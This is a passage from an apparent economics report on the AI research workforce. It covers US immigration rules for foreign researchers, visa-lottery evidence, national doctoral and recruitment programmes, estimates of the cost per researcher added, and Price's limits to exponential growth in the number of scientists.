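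### Whether later entrants are less productive

If the people best suited to research enter first, each expansion of the workforce brings in weaker researchers. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that this explains a substantial part of the long fall in research productivity, the progress each researcher produces. In their model, workers choose between research and other jobs according to their abilities. They combined the model with data on how earnings vary within research and within other work, and the results suggest that researchers' average ability fell substantially as their numbers grew.

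Doubling research output can require a much larger pay rise if new researchers are less productive than existing ones. Suppose that 100 researchers produce 10 units of research each and that the next 100 would produce 6 each. Doubling the workforce then raises output by 60%, from 1,000 units to 1,600. If every later doubling also adds 60%, the workforce has to grow by a factor of about 2.8 to double output. With a labor supply elasticity of 2, that means raising pay by 67%, instead of the 41% needed if new researchers were equally productive.

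Ekerdt and Wu argue that the fall in average ability is temporary, because it continues only while research takes a growing share of workers. This is somewhat reassuring for the long run, but not for a field trying to grow by 23% a year. Earnings are also an imperfect measure of ability, since they depend partly on bargaining and luck.

In AI, the average newcomer could be better than the average veteran. Those who entered the field before about 2012 were the few who happened to care about neural networks when there was little money in them, rather than the ablest possible researchers. Higher pay and public attention now attract strong physicists and engineers who would never have considered the field before. Laboratories that reject most applicants can also keep their standards up for a while. But this advantage should fade as the field grows, because the ablest people in neighbouring fields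 are also limited in number. At the field's present size, the advantage may roughly offset the fall in average ability that growth would otherwise cause, though no one has tested this for AI.

### What other sciences lose

People who switch to AI leave other work undone. The number of computer scientists more than doubled during the 1990s, while the number of people in other scientific and technical occupations grew by 14%, about half as fast as the number of employed graduates. By 2000, more than half of all American science and technology workers with a bachelor's or master's degree were computer scientists. Computing may have drawn people away from the other fields, though employers in those fields may also have wanted fewer people.

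How much other fields lose when people move into AI research depends on what those people would otherwise have done. Many would not have stayed in science. Even before the current boom, Romer described "dead-end postdoctoral positions" as increasingly common in some fields, and universities still train far more doctoral graduates than they have professorships to fill. Physics loses nothing when a physicist who would have gone to a bank or a software company joins an AI laboratory instead. Since most switchers come from software, software companies and their customers probably lose the most, but a software company can replace an engineer more easily than a university can replace a leading scientist.

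This reply is weaker for the best researchers. AI laboratories compete hardest for people with strong records, who are also the most likely to have become professors and trained students. If AI employers hired 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 new doctorates in physics, mathematics and neuroscience each year, they would take a fifth of them but perhaps a much larger share of the strongest candidates. Years later, these subjects, which supply some of the people who switch into AI, would have fewer good supervisors.

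## Immigration rules and the movement of researchers

Most doctoral students in American computing departments come from other countries, so growth of the US research workforce depends on who may enter and stay. The Computing Research Association's 2025 survey counts the nonresidents among these students, meaning those from abroad without permanent residence.

| 2025 | Nonresident share of everyone counted | Nonresident share where residency is known |
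|---|---|---|
| Applications, all computing doctorates | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Offers, all computing doctorates | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| New doctoral students, computer science | 64.1% | 69.7% |
| All doctoral students, computer science | 57.2% | 66.3% |
| Doctorates awarded, computer science | 50.4% | 64.2% |

Most of the gap in the middle column between foreign students' share of entrants (64.1%) and their share of graduates (50.4%) comes from missing records, so it is not good evidence that dependence on foreign students is rising fast. Departments did not know the residency of 410 of their 1,909 graduates, and leaving out students of unknown residency shrinks the gap to 5.5 points. Foreign applications are also less likely to lead to an offer (11.6%, compared with 15.8% for domestic ones).

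The Council of Economic Advisers found that non-citizens have earned more than half of American doctorates in AI-related subjects every year since 2003, and 59% in 2022. They earned about half of the master's degrees but only 11% of the bachelor's degrees, so the United States recruits its foreign researchers mainly as graduate students.

Most foreign students who earn computing doctorates in the United States stay at first. Of the 2025 graduates whose location the Computing Research Association knows, 93% took their first job in the country, but that figure includes Americans. If all 104 people who left were foreign, about 89% of the foreign graduates stayed. The true share is likely lower, because departments had lost track of another 621 graduates and people who go abroad are probably harder to trace.

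The stay rate, the share of foreign graduates still living in the country of their degree some years later, falls slowly after graduation. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022), in the CSET study *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, found that about 77% of foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and technology between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in early 2017. For Chinese and Indian graduates, the two largest groups, the share was close to 90%. All the graduates in the study chose whether to stay while older immigration rules were in force.

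### The fall in master's enrolment

Master's programmes shrank much faster than doctoral ones. In the 122 departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey in both years, master's enrolment fell 24.9%, from 59,107 in 2024 to 44,363 in 2025. Visas are a plausible cause, because foreigners make up such a large share of these students, but there is only enough data for a partial answer.

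The loss of 14,744 students has three parts. The number of new students fell by 3,399, which accounts for 23% of the loss. The departments also awarded 27,515 degrees, 4,834 more than the number of students who had entered in 2024, so about a third of the loss would have happened even with a steady intake. The remaining 6,500 or so students, 44% of the loss, left without a degree, did not return, or were counted in only one of the two years. This group would include students with visa trouble as well as ordinary dropouts. The split is rough because slightly different departments answered each question.

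The Computing Research Association names fewer entrants, the graduation of the large classes admitted in 2021 and 2022, and visa problems as likely causes, but does not measure any of them. The State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks in May and June 2025, shortly before the autumn intake. But in the association's fixed group of departments, the number of new computer science students fell by 10.3% at master's level and by 12.9% at bachelor's level, where few students are foreign. A general loss of interest in computing could therefore explain much of the fall in new master's students.

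### The American route, stage by stage

A foreign researcher who trains in the United States usually needs a student visa, then permission to work after graduating, then an H-1B work visa, and finally permanent residence. An O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", can replace the H-1B.

| Stage | Yearly cap | Time allowed or waiting time | Main changes, 2025–2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
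|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student visa (F-1) | None | Length of the degree | Four-year limit on stays | Struck down by a court |
| Work after graduation (OPT) | None | 1 year, or 3 in science and technology | Fees of up to $100,000 per student | Proposed |
| H-1B | 65,000, plus 20,000 for holders of American advanced degrees | Yearly draw, then up to 6 years of work | Selection weighted by pay | In force |
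| | | | $100,000 payment for hires from abroad | Blocked by courts |
| | | | $103,265 fee on capped petitions | Proposed |
| O-1 | None | Up to 3 years, renewable | Outside the H-1B fees and draw | |
| Permanent residence through work | About 140,000, including families | More than a decade for many Indians | Eight large sponsors suspended | In force when reported in October |

Students on US visas can currently stay for as long as their degrees take. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a rule that would have capped most stays at four years and required students to apply for an extension to stay longer. Since the median computing doctorate takes seven years, nearly every doctoral student would have needed an extension and could have been refused in the middle of a thesis. A federal court suspended the rule the day before it was due to take effect and struck it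 down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* (2026). DHS may still appeal. Its earlier appeal against the suspension was pending in November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026).

A smaller dispute concerns internships, one way laboratories get to know doctoral students. In August 2026 the government restricted work during a degree to training that the degree requires of every student, which ruled out optional internships taken for credit. Another judge suspended the restriction nationwide on 17 November, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026).

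Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign graduates work for 12 months, and those with science and technology degrees for another 24, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes $70K Per-student OPT Fee*. IANS's *Indian students face $70,000 OPT fee under US plan* (2026) reports that DHS counted 194,554 people on OPT in 2024, and 95,384 on the 24-month extension. IFP's *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) cites government records showing that 67% of foreign doctoral graduates use OPT.

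In October 2026, DHS (2026) proposed charging universities $70,000 for a student's first OPT recommendation and $30,000 for each later one, including for the extension. It argues that the fees would deter fraud and protect American workers. Comments closed on 9 November, and the proposal had not become a rule by early December. If it does, it would take effect 60 days after publication and would not apply to people who already have permission to work, according to El Cronista's *F-1 students could face a $70,000 fee to work in the US* (2026).

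IFP, a think tank that campaigns for more skilled immigration, estimates that the fees would cut participation by 23% to 99%, a range too wide to be very informative. It also surveyed foreign students and recent graduates, who were 40–80% less likely to say they would try to stay. People often overstate such reactions, and these respondents had an incentive to do so.

AI researchers would probably be among the last to lose their places. The fee is small compared with frontier laboratory salaries, and universities could pass it on to the employer. DHS expects universities to recommend only their most promising students. The people most at risk are those who need some low-paid years before they become valuable: a new graduate joining a start-up, or a doctoral graduate seeking a postdoctoral post on a university salary.

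**The H-1B.** Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) gives the caps shown in the table. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt, but companies have for years requested far more visas than the caps allow. The government used to choose among candidates by simple lottery. Since the 2026 draw, it has given each candidate one to four lottery entries, depending on how the offered pay compares with pay for similar jobs nearby.

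If each entry has a chance p of being drawn, a candidate with k entries who takes part in n yearly draws succeeds with a probability of about

1 − (1 − p)^(k × n)

The table below sets p at 15% for illustration.

| Pay level | Entries | Chance in one draw | Chance over three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (entry level) | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| II (qualified) | 2 | 28% | 62% |
| III (experienced) | 3 | 39% | 77% |
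| IV (fully competent) | 4 | 48% | 86% |

Frontier laboratories gain from this system because they can offer salaries at the top level. University spin-offs and small firms that pay partly in shares do worse. The last column shows why OPT matters. A graduate with three years of work permission can usually enter three draws, while one with a single year gets one.

The Labor Department has proposed raising all four pay levels. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) reports that the top level would start at the 88th percentile of pay for the job, up from the 67th. The proposal was not in force on 4 December.

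There are two separate charges of about $100,000. President Trump imposed the first, on H-1B visas, by proclamation in September 2025 and extended it a year later to 21 September 2027, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* (2026). It mainly affected workers hired from outside the country. Foreign graduates of American universities could avoid it by changing status without leaving, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* (2026). A judge in Boston ruled in June 2026 that the charge was an unlawful tax, according to Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers* (2026). A judge in California blocked it on procedural grounds in September, and appeals were under way in three circuits by October. In December, Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm still described the charge as unenforceable.

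DHS proposed the second charge, of $103,265, in late August 2026. It would apply to every petition under the cap, including those for holders of American master's degrees and doctorates, whom the first charge mostly did not affect. It would add at most about a tenth to the first-year cost of a researcher at a laboratory that pays $1 million or more a year, but more than two-thirds at a start-up that pays $150,000. If DHS adopts it, foreign researchers who leave university are likely to concentrate further in the richest companies.

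The O-1 visa has no cap or lottery, and an employer that pays for fast processing can get a decision within weeks. An applicant who has not won a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published research, judging others' work and high pay. These criteria suit researchers with several well-cited papers, but engineers whose best work is secret may struggle to document it.

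Permanent residence takes longer because the law limits any one country to about 7% of the yearly total. At the end of 2025, the main queue for people with advanced degrees had reached Indians who joined in 2013 and Chinese applicants who joined in 2021. Workers can renew an H-1B while they wait, but changing jobs or starting a company is harder.

Long waits for permanent residency drive some people away. Kahn and MacGarvie (2020), in *The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs*, compared graduates whose waits differed because of their nationality and graduation date. Each year of delay lowered the stay rate of Chinese doctoral graduates by 2.4 percentage points. The stay rate was 8.9 points lower among Indian graduates who faced delays of at least five and a half years.

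Most employers must also obtain a labour certificate, which is meant to show that no qualified American is available. By October 2026 the Labor Department had stopped accepting or processing certificate requests from eight large sponsors, including Microsoft, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). Leading researchers can apply in categories that need no certificate, so the suspension mostly affects engineers.

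### What earlier visa limits did

Congress raised the H-1B cap from 65,000 to 115,000 in 1999 and to 195,000 in 2001, then let it return to 65,000 in 2004. Kerr and Lincoln (2010), in *The Supply Side of Innovation*, used these changes to measure how skilled immigrants affect patenting. They compared American cities that depended heavily on the programme with cities that did not, and identified Chinese and Indian inventors by their names on patents. When the national H-1B population grew by 10%, patenting by these inventors grew by 1–4% more in cities that were one standard deviation more dependent on the programme. Total patenting rose by less than 1%, and most of the increase appears to have come from immigrants, since patenting by inventors with English names changed little.

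Comparing cities by how much they rely on H-1B workers can mislead, because the cities that rely on them most are also technology centres, which may have grown for other reasons at the same time. A lottery avoids this problem by assigning visas at random. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) used two lotteries, for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, that divided the last remaining visas among firms that had applied on the same day. It linked the results to tax and patent records and found that winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a firm's patents, with estimates precise enough to rule out moderate effects in most cases. Winners also employed few or no extra people in total, which suggests that the visa holders largely took the place of other workers.

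The two findings are compatible if a typical firm that loses the draw can hire a similar worker instead. Many firms in those lotteries wanted programmers for ordinary commercial work. The few people who know how to train a large model are harder to replace. Consistent with this, Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found in *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022) that start-ups with better luck in the lottery were more likely to raise venture capital and go public, and obtained more patents. AI firms probably resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the average firm in the lottery, though no one has run the lottery comparison for AI firms alone.

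Companies with offices abroad can also respond to visa limits by moving work there. Glennon (2023), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied American multinationals after the visa cap fell in 2004 and when the government later rationed visas by lottery. For each visa refused, these companies hired about 0.4 more people in their foreign offices, and the most international firms hired about 0.9 more. Most of the new jobs were in Canada, India and China. The figures cover employees of all kinds, not only researchers, and the people hired abroad were not necessarily the people refused visas.

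### Whether refused researchers are lost or relocated

For the United States, a researcher who goes elsewhere is gone. For worldwide progress in AI, what counts is whether that person still does research and how much they get done. If s is the share of refused people who continue in AI research somewhere else, and q is their output there relative to what they would have produced in the United States, then

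share of research lost = 1 − s × q

If 80% of the researchers continue their work and produce three-quarters as much as they otherwise would, the world loses 40% of the research the whole group would have done. If 95% continue and produce 90% as much, it loses about 15%.

Nobody appears to have tracked individual AI researchers after they were refused visas, so the share who stay in the field has to be estimated from related groups. Skilled migrants respond quickly to American restrictions. Brinatti and Guo found in *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy* (2023) that skilled workers' applications to settle in Canada rose by roughly 30% after the United States began refusing more H-1B petitions in 2017. Trained AI researchers have more job offers than most of these migrants, so the great majority would probably stay in the field.

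The Council of Economic Advisers provides the most direct evidence on AI researchers. It reported that more than half of the non-citizens with AI doctorates who had left the United States said immigration problems were relevant to their decision. It also estimated, from the careers of authors at a leading machine-learning conference, that the number of AI doctoral graduates leaving the country almost exactly matched the number arriving with foreign degrees. This estimate cannot show whether some of those who left also stopped doing research, because the sample includes only people who kept publishing.

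The value of q depends on the destination. Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, compared foreign students whose Fulbright grants required them to go home after studying in the United States with similar students who were free to stay. Those who had to return to poorer countries did markedly less influential research than their counterparts, while those from rich countries did about as well. Prato (2025), in *The Global Race for Talent*, found that inventors who moved between Europe and the United States patented about a third more after moving. Inventors choose to move when they expect to do better, so people who are refused visas might lose less than that.

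AI research outside the United States has also become stronger. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, two of the 25 most prolific AI research institutions were in China in 2019, and six were by 2022. DeepSeek built competitive models with a team that had trained almost entirely in China. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in London and Zurich, so a laboratory that cannot get someone a US visa can often employ them elsewhere. That keeps q high for the people laboratories most want. It is lower for a researcher who returns to a country with little computing power and few colleagues in the field.

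Barriers at the start of a career probably reduce the world's supply of researchers more than later barriers do. A person refused an H-1B already has the skills and will usually take them to another employer. Someone who cannot get a student visa at 22 may never enter the field, unless a university in another country offers them a place. American departments could not easily replace foreign students with Americans. They made 5,955 doctoral offers in 2025 and received 10,817 domestic applications, many from people who had applied to several departments. To make as many offers without foreign applicants, they would have had to accept more than half of those applications, instead of 15.8%.

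The direct effect on the number of researchers is still small. Of the 442 new AI doctoral graduates who took jobs in 2024, about 280 would be foreign if AI has the same nonresident share as computer science. If half of them had to leave, and the world lost 40% of their research, the loss would equal about 57 researchers a year, roughly 1% of the 4,800 extra people the ten companies tracked by Zeki Data need to keep growing at 23%. Barring new foreign doctoral students would have a larger effect, but only after five or more years. The estimate treats researchers as interchangeable, so it could understate the harm if a few of the very best left.

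### Dependence elsewhere

Other rich countries also rely on foreign researchers. According to the OECD's *Education at a Glance* series, international students made up around four in ten doctoral students across all subjects in the United Kingdom in the early 2020s, and more than a third in Canada. The share was about a quarter in the United States and, on average, in the European Union. The EU figure overstates how exposed European universities are to immigration rules, because it includes students from other member states, who need no visa.

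Canada keeps a smaller share of its graduates than the United States does. The Computing Research Association could locate the first jobs of only 73 people who earned computing doctorates in Canada in 2025. Of these, 49% stayed and 29% went to the United States. Departments did not know where another 67 had gone. Canada gains skilled migrants when the United States tightens its rules, but it still loses some of its own doctoral graduates to American employers. Several governments now compete openly for skilled migrants. China, for example, has a K visa for young scientists and engineers.

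## National programmes to train and attract researchers

The Council of Economic Advisers found in January 2025 that China awards more bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States in the subjects that lead to AI research, and that both numbers are growing faster in China. The gap has probably widened since then, because China has kept adding doctoral places while American universities have cut theirs. Other governments also pay to train AI researchers or recruit them from abroad, though on a much smaller scale.

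### How many graduates each country produces

The Council of Economic Advisers judged 154 of the 2,320 subjects in American degree records relevant to AI. China publishes graduate numbers only for broad groups such as "science" and "engineering", so the Council used those two groups to compare the countries. In American records, these groups include more than 95% of the graduates in AI-relevant subjects, but about a third of the graduates in them studied something else, such as forest engineering.

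By this measure China awarded nearly six times as many bachelor's degrees as the United States in 2022, although its population is 4.2 times as large. It awarded 65% more doctorates than the United States in 2018 and 99% more in 2022. Because the American number hardly changed, China's must have grown by about 5% a year. India also awards more of these bachelor's degrees than the United States, but not more doctorates.

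The size of China's lead depends heavily on who is counting.

| Science and technology doctorates | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2022 | | | 99% |
| ITIF, 2022 | 50,970 | 33,820 | 51% |
| NCSES, 2022 for China, 2023 for the US | about 53,000 | about 45,000 | 18% |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues, forecast for 2025 | over 77,000 | about 40,000 | 93% |

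The second row comes from *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank, and the third from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering. Their totals for China nearly agree. They differ mainly in how many American doctorates they include, which also changes the year China overtook the United States, from 2007 in ITIF's count to 2019 in NCSES's. Chinese statistics put computer science under engineering, according to a note to NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by field and selected country* (2026), so no count isolates it.

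Comparisons of bachelor's degrees also depend on which fields and countries are counted. NCSES's *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education*, which includes the social sciences, gives 2020 totals of 2.5 million for India, 2.0 million for China and 900,000 for the United States, so China's total was little more than twice the American one. For engineering and computer science alone, the Council on Competitiveness' *US vs. China Investments in Higher Education and Scientific Research* (2025) puts China's yearly graduates at about 1.25 million, five times the American total. This is a better guide to the pool of potential AI researchers. The AI Index names the United States, Spain, Brazil and the United Kingdom as leading producers of graduates in information and communications technology, but it leaves out China and India, presumably because its source has no comparable figures for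 them.

China produces more graduates than the United States but has not yet produced more leading researchers. The Council of Economic Advisers found that American universities trained 90% more of the top AI researchers with doctorates than Chinese universities did, judged by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Given China's 99% lead in science and engineering doctorates, an American doctorate in these fields was nearly four times as likely as a Chinese one to produce a top AI researcher. Many of the American-trained researchers came from China, so the comparison reflects the doctoral programmes more than the students.

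### Larger intakes in China

The latest Chinese figures, which cover all subjects, are in the education ministry's annual statistical communiqué, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). The 2011 baseline is from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Number of Postgraduate Students by Field of Study*.

| Doctoral students in China, all subjects | 2011 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New students | 65,559 | 201,600 | 8.4% |
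| All students | 271,261 | 753,600 | 7.6% |
| Graduates | 50,289 | 112,900 | 5.9% |

Growth has been faster recently. China had 612,500 doctoral students in 2023, according to the University of Marburg's *China to boost talent pool in science and technology* (2024), so the total rose by 23% in two years. In October 2024 the Communist Party and the central government told universities to expand doctoral training further, especially in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, and promised more money. The instructions, summarised in Qilu Evening News' *提升博士专业学位授权点占比* (2024), also call for a larger share of professional doctorates and for universities to move weaker students out of doctoral programmes more readily.

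The central government also decides which subjects grow. A ministry notice of January 2026 raised undergraduate quotas in basic sciences, new interdisciplinary fields and subjects in high demand (Zou, 2026, *Ministry to optimize the structure and scale of university enrollment*). By June, leading universities had announced extra places for that autumn, mostly in AI, chips, new materials and similar fields. Southeast University alone added 600, according to China Daily's *China's top universities expand enrollment in AI, strategic fields* (2026). According to another China Daily report, 38 universities with a special status have 441 new doctoral programmes and 454 new master's programmes, and have been pioneers in fields including AI. None of these documents gives a national number of AI places or a budget for them.

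### Centres, chairs and recruitment funds elsewhere

The United Kingdom funds doctoral students in groups through Centres for Doctoral Training. Each centre admits a cohort every year, teaches it together and places many of its students with companies. Times Higher Education reported that the first 16 AI centres would support 1,000 students over five years, with £100 million from the government, £78 million from industry and £23 million from universities. UKRI, the public body that funds most British research, later awarded £117 million to 12 more centres. A UKRI official quoted by Business Biscuit said partners had added £110 million in cash or in kind, such as the use of facilities.

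UKRI has since announced over 320 more doctoral places, starting in 2026, but few of them are in AI. According to UKRI, only three of the 18 awards concern AI and data, and all three apply them to biology.

Canada's 2017 budget set aside C$125 million for a national AI strategy, which created the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and supported institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Each chair gives a professor several years of research funding and part of their salary, and the professor trains students. More than 120 people have held chairs. The 2021 budget extended the strategy with up to C$443.8 million over ten years.

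Several governments now compete for researchers who are already trained. In May 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million for 2025–2027 under the slogan "Choose Europe", open to researchers in all the sciences. A month later the UK announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, including team members, in the eight priority sectors of its Industrial Strategy, such as life sciences and digital technologies. China's K visa, in force since October 2025, costs the state little and lets holders enter without an invitation from a Chinese employer.

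From 2019 South Korea funded AI graduate schools, each with up to 19 billion won over ten years. India's AI mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about 10,370 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, is intended to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, though most of its money goes to computing and start-ups. The United States has recently focused on schools. A presidential order of April 2025 set up a national AI competition for pupils and told agencies to support teacher training and apprenticeships, but a 15-year-old pupil would not finish a doctorate until about age 28.

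| Programme | Start | Public money | People | Stage, on announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctoral centres, first round | 2019 | £100 million | 1,000 doctoral students | Last students finish about 2027 |
| UK doctoral centres, second round | 2024 | £117 million | about 1,000 (estimate below) | Third of five intakes |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 2017 | part of C$125 million, then of C$443.8 million | over 120 professors | Second phase |
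| UK Global Talent Fund | 2025 | £54 million | 60–80 researchers | Runs for five years |
| Choose Europe | 2025 | €500 million | no single target | Runs to 2027 |
| India's AI mission | 2024 | part of about $1.25 billion | 500 doctoral students | Runs for five years |

### From announced places to added researchers

A thousand funded places do not produce a thousand additional researchers. Some of the students would have trained in AI anyway, some will drop out, and some graduates will do other work:

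added researchers = places × share who would not otherwise have entered AI research × share who finish × share of those who then do AI research

The centres in the UK's second round take five yearly cohorts for four-year doctorates, starting in the academic year 2024–25, according to the UKRI call for applications. UKRI has announced the funding but not the total number of places. The first round cost about £201,000 per student, counting funding from all sources. At that cost, £227 million would fund about 1,130 places, or about 900 if the cost per student is raised by a quarter for inflation. A reasonable estimate is about 1,000 places.

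No one has published the three shares, so the columns below use assumptions.

| UK doctoral centres, second round | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would not otherwise have entered AI research | 25%: 250 | 50%: 500 | 75%: 750 |
| Finish | 80%: 200 | 85%: 425 | 90%: 675 |
| Do AI research afterwards | 20%: 40 | 40%: 170 | 60%: 405 |
| Added per year, 2028–2032 | 8 | 34 | 81 |
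| Total cost per added researcher | £5.7 million | £1.3 million | £0.6 million |

The last share is low even in the middle column because the centres train students to apply AI in areas such as healthcare, agriculture and the environment. A graduate who uses a model to study crop disease may do valuable work without improving AI systems, and so is not part of the AI research workforce. Cost per added researcher is therefore a harsh measure of the scheme, which has other aims.

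The government confirmed the money in October 2023, but the first students finish in 2028 and the average student finishes in 2030. If the ten companies tracked by Zeki Data kept growing at 23% a year, they would need about 8,900 more people in the year to August 2030. The middle estimate of 34 added researchers would be 0.4% of that. The field also loses some work while the students train. If 100 of them would otherwise have gone straight into AI research jobs, the loss is 400 person-years, which the 170 added researchers would need more than two years to make up.

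China's expansion is large enough to matter more. If 80% of the 201,600 people who started doctorates in 2025 finish, about 161,000 will graduate around 2030, some 48,000 more than in 2025. If 2% of the additional graduates specialise in AI, a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, China would produce about 970 more AI doctorates a year, over twice the 442 new AI doctoral graduates counted in the United States and Canada in 2024. If half of them then did AI research, the increase would be about 480 researchers a year, minus those who would have entered the field without a doctorate. *Unpacking China's Reforms in Doctoral Education* (2025) warns that rapid expansion makes it hard to maintain standards, which could weaken this gain.

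### Whether to pay for places or for jobs

In any year, the number of people who enter research can't exceed the number of trained people who want the work or the number of jobs open to them. If 1,000 trained people compete for 600 research jobs, funding 200 more jobs adds 200 researchers, but funding 200 more doctoral places adds none. With 600 people and 1,000 jobs, the doctoral places add 200 researchers and the extra jobs add none. A surplus of jobs does raise pay and draw more people in over time, but slowly. Romer's case for subsidising training and Goolsbee's finding that much research money goes into higher pay both rest on the assumption that trained people are scarce.

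In the United States, demand for AI workers seems to be growing faster than the supply of graduates. Job postings that ask for AI software skills grew by 31.7% a year from 2015 to 2022, while doctorates relevant to AI software grew by 2.9% a year and bachelor's and master's degrees by a little over 8%. The Council of Economic Advisers, which compiled these figures, warns against comparing the absolute numbers of postings and degrees, and employers may have started to mention AI in advertisements for jobs they already had. But very few people with new computing doctorates are unemployed, which also suggests that demand is strong. A government that subsidised research jobs at AI companies would mostly be paying for people those companies already want to hire.

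Some of China's rapid growth in doctoral places may be a way to keep young people out of a weak job market. Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* (2024) expect that the growth could leave more graduates struggling to find work. The government has used graduate places to delay unemployment before. Li, Liu and Li describe how it sought to raise postgraduate enrolment by 27.7% in 2003, when a first wave of new graduates met hiring freezes during the SARS epidemic. Students in AI could still become researchers, since Chinese laboratories are hiring, but the national total of doctoral places is a poor measure of what the policy adds to research.

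Research chairs can fund both the training and the recruitment of researchers. If every one of Canada's 120 or so chairs had created a new professorship, and each professor graduated 0.45 doctoral students a year, as the typical American computing professor does, the chairs would add about 54 doctorates a year. If half the holders would have been professors in Canada anyway, the figure drops to 27. Chairs may still be the best use of a small budget in AI, where popular professors are already short of time, and some of the new graduates will become professors.

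There seems to be no published study of how many researchers any of these AI programmes added, though UKRI could produce one by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. The nearest evidence is about engineers. *Education and Invention* (2016), by Otto Toivanen and Lotta Väänänen, compared Finns who grew up near a technical university with those who grew up further away, assuming that distance affected invention only by influencing whether people studied engineering. It found that engineering degrees made people more likely to patent, and calculated that three new technical universities had raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by 20%. So additional places can increase the number of inventors, at least in a country whose industry has jobs for them, but in Finland this took decades.

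### Adding researchers or moving them

A doctoral place can add a researcher to the world total, while a recruitment grant mostly moves an existing researcher to another country. The UK's Global Talent Fund costs about £770,000 for each researcher it brings in, less than the middle estimate of £1.3 million for each researcher added by the doctoral centres, and it brings in experienced people within a year or two. That looks like good value for the UK, but the world gains only the additional work that researchers do after moving. If they do a third more work, as Prato found for inventors who moved between Europe and the United States, the fund pays about £2.3 million for the equivalent of one more researcher.

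Recruitment can still raise total output by moving researchers from crowded laboratories to well-funded ones, although the same money might have done as much where they already worked. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied a Chinese scheme for early-career scientists in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023). The scheme attracted strong scientists but not the very best. After returning to China, they published more papers as senior author than comparable colleagues who had stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams.

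For decades the United States benefited most from the movement of researchers between countries. Simon (2026) uses the term "capture effect" for the way American universities attract strong foreign students, bring them into their research networks and keep many of them for their most productive years. Analysts disagree about how fast that advantage is eroding. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the share of top AI researchers who worked for American companies fell from 59% to 42% between 2019 and 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, see lasting American strength that depends on Chinese talent. Both can be right, because the American share can fall without anyone leaving if the number of researchers grows faster elsewhere.

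Other governments have a chance to recruit AI researchers from the United States, where 60% of foreign AI doctoral graduates reported trouble with immigration, compared with 12% of those in other countries. But competing recruitment schemes tend to cancel out. If Britain, Canada and the European Union each recruit 100 researchers from the other two, all three spend money without any net gain in researchers.

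Training a student in one country and employing the graduate in another can add researchers whom neither country would have produced alone. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China's large inflow of researchers consists mainly of people who earned a bachelor's degree in China and a doctorate in the United States before returning home. China's new doctoral programmes may admit some of the students whom American universities turn away.

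## Why exponential growth in the number of scientists must end

Scholarships, visas and higher pay can enlarge the AI research workforce, but they cannot make it grow faster than the population forever. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made this argument about science as a whole in four lectures published as *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He had counted scientists, journals and papers back to the 1660s and found that all three grew by a roughly constant percentage a year.

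### Price's argument

By Price's measures, science doubled every 10 to 15 years, or grew by about 5–7% a year. Very good work alone doubled every 20 years, according to a 1963 review of his book in The New York Review of Books. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) attributes exponential growth to new science building on old. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and each new paper requires about 12 citations, so the literature grows by a twelfth, or 8%, each year. The number of authors grows in a similar way, with newcomers adding perhaps 17% each year and departures removing 10%, for net growth of 7%.

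The human population grows much more slowly than the number of scientists. In 1963 scientific workers made up about 2% of the American labour force. If their number rose another hundredfold, Price wrote in a passage quoted by Today in Science History, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". A hundredfold rise takes between six and seven doublings, so he estimated that this "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. He exaggerated slightly, because a hundred times 2% is two scientists for every worker, which is fewer than one for every resident. One or two more doublings would make up the difference.

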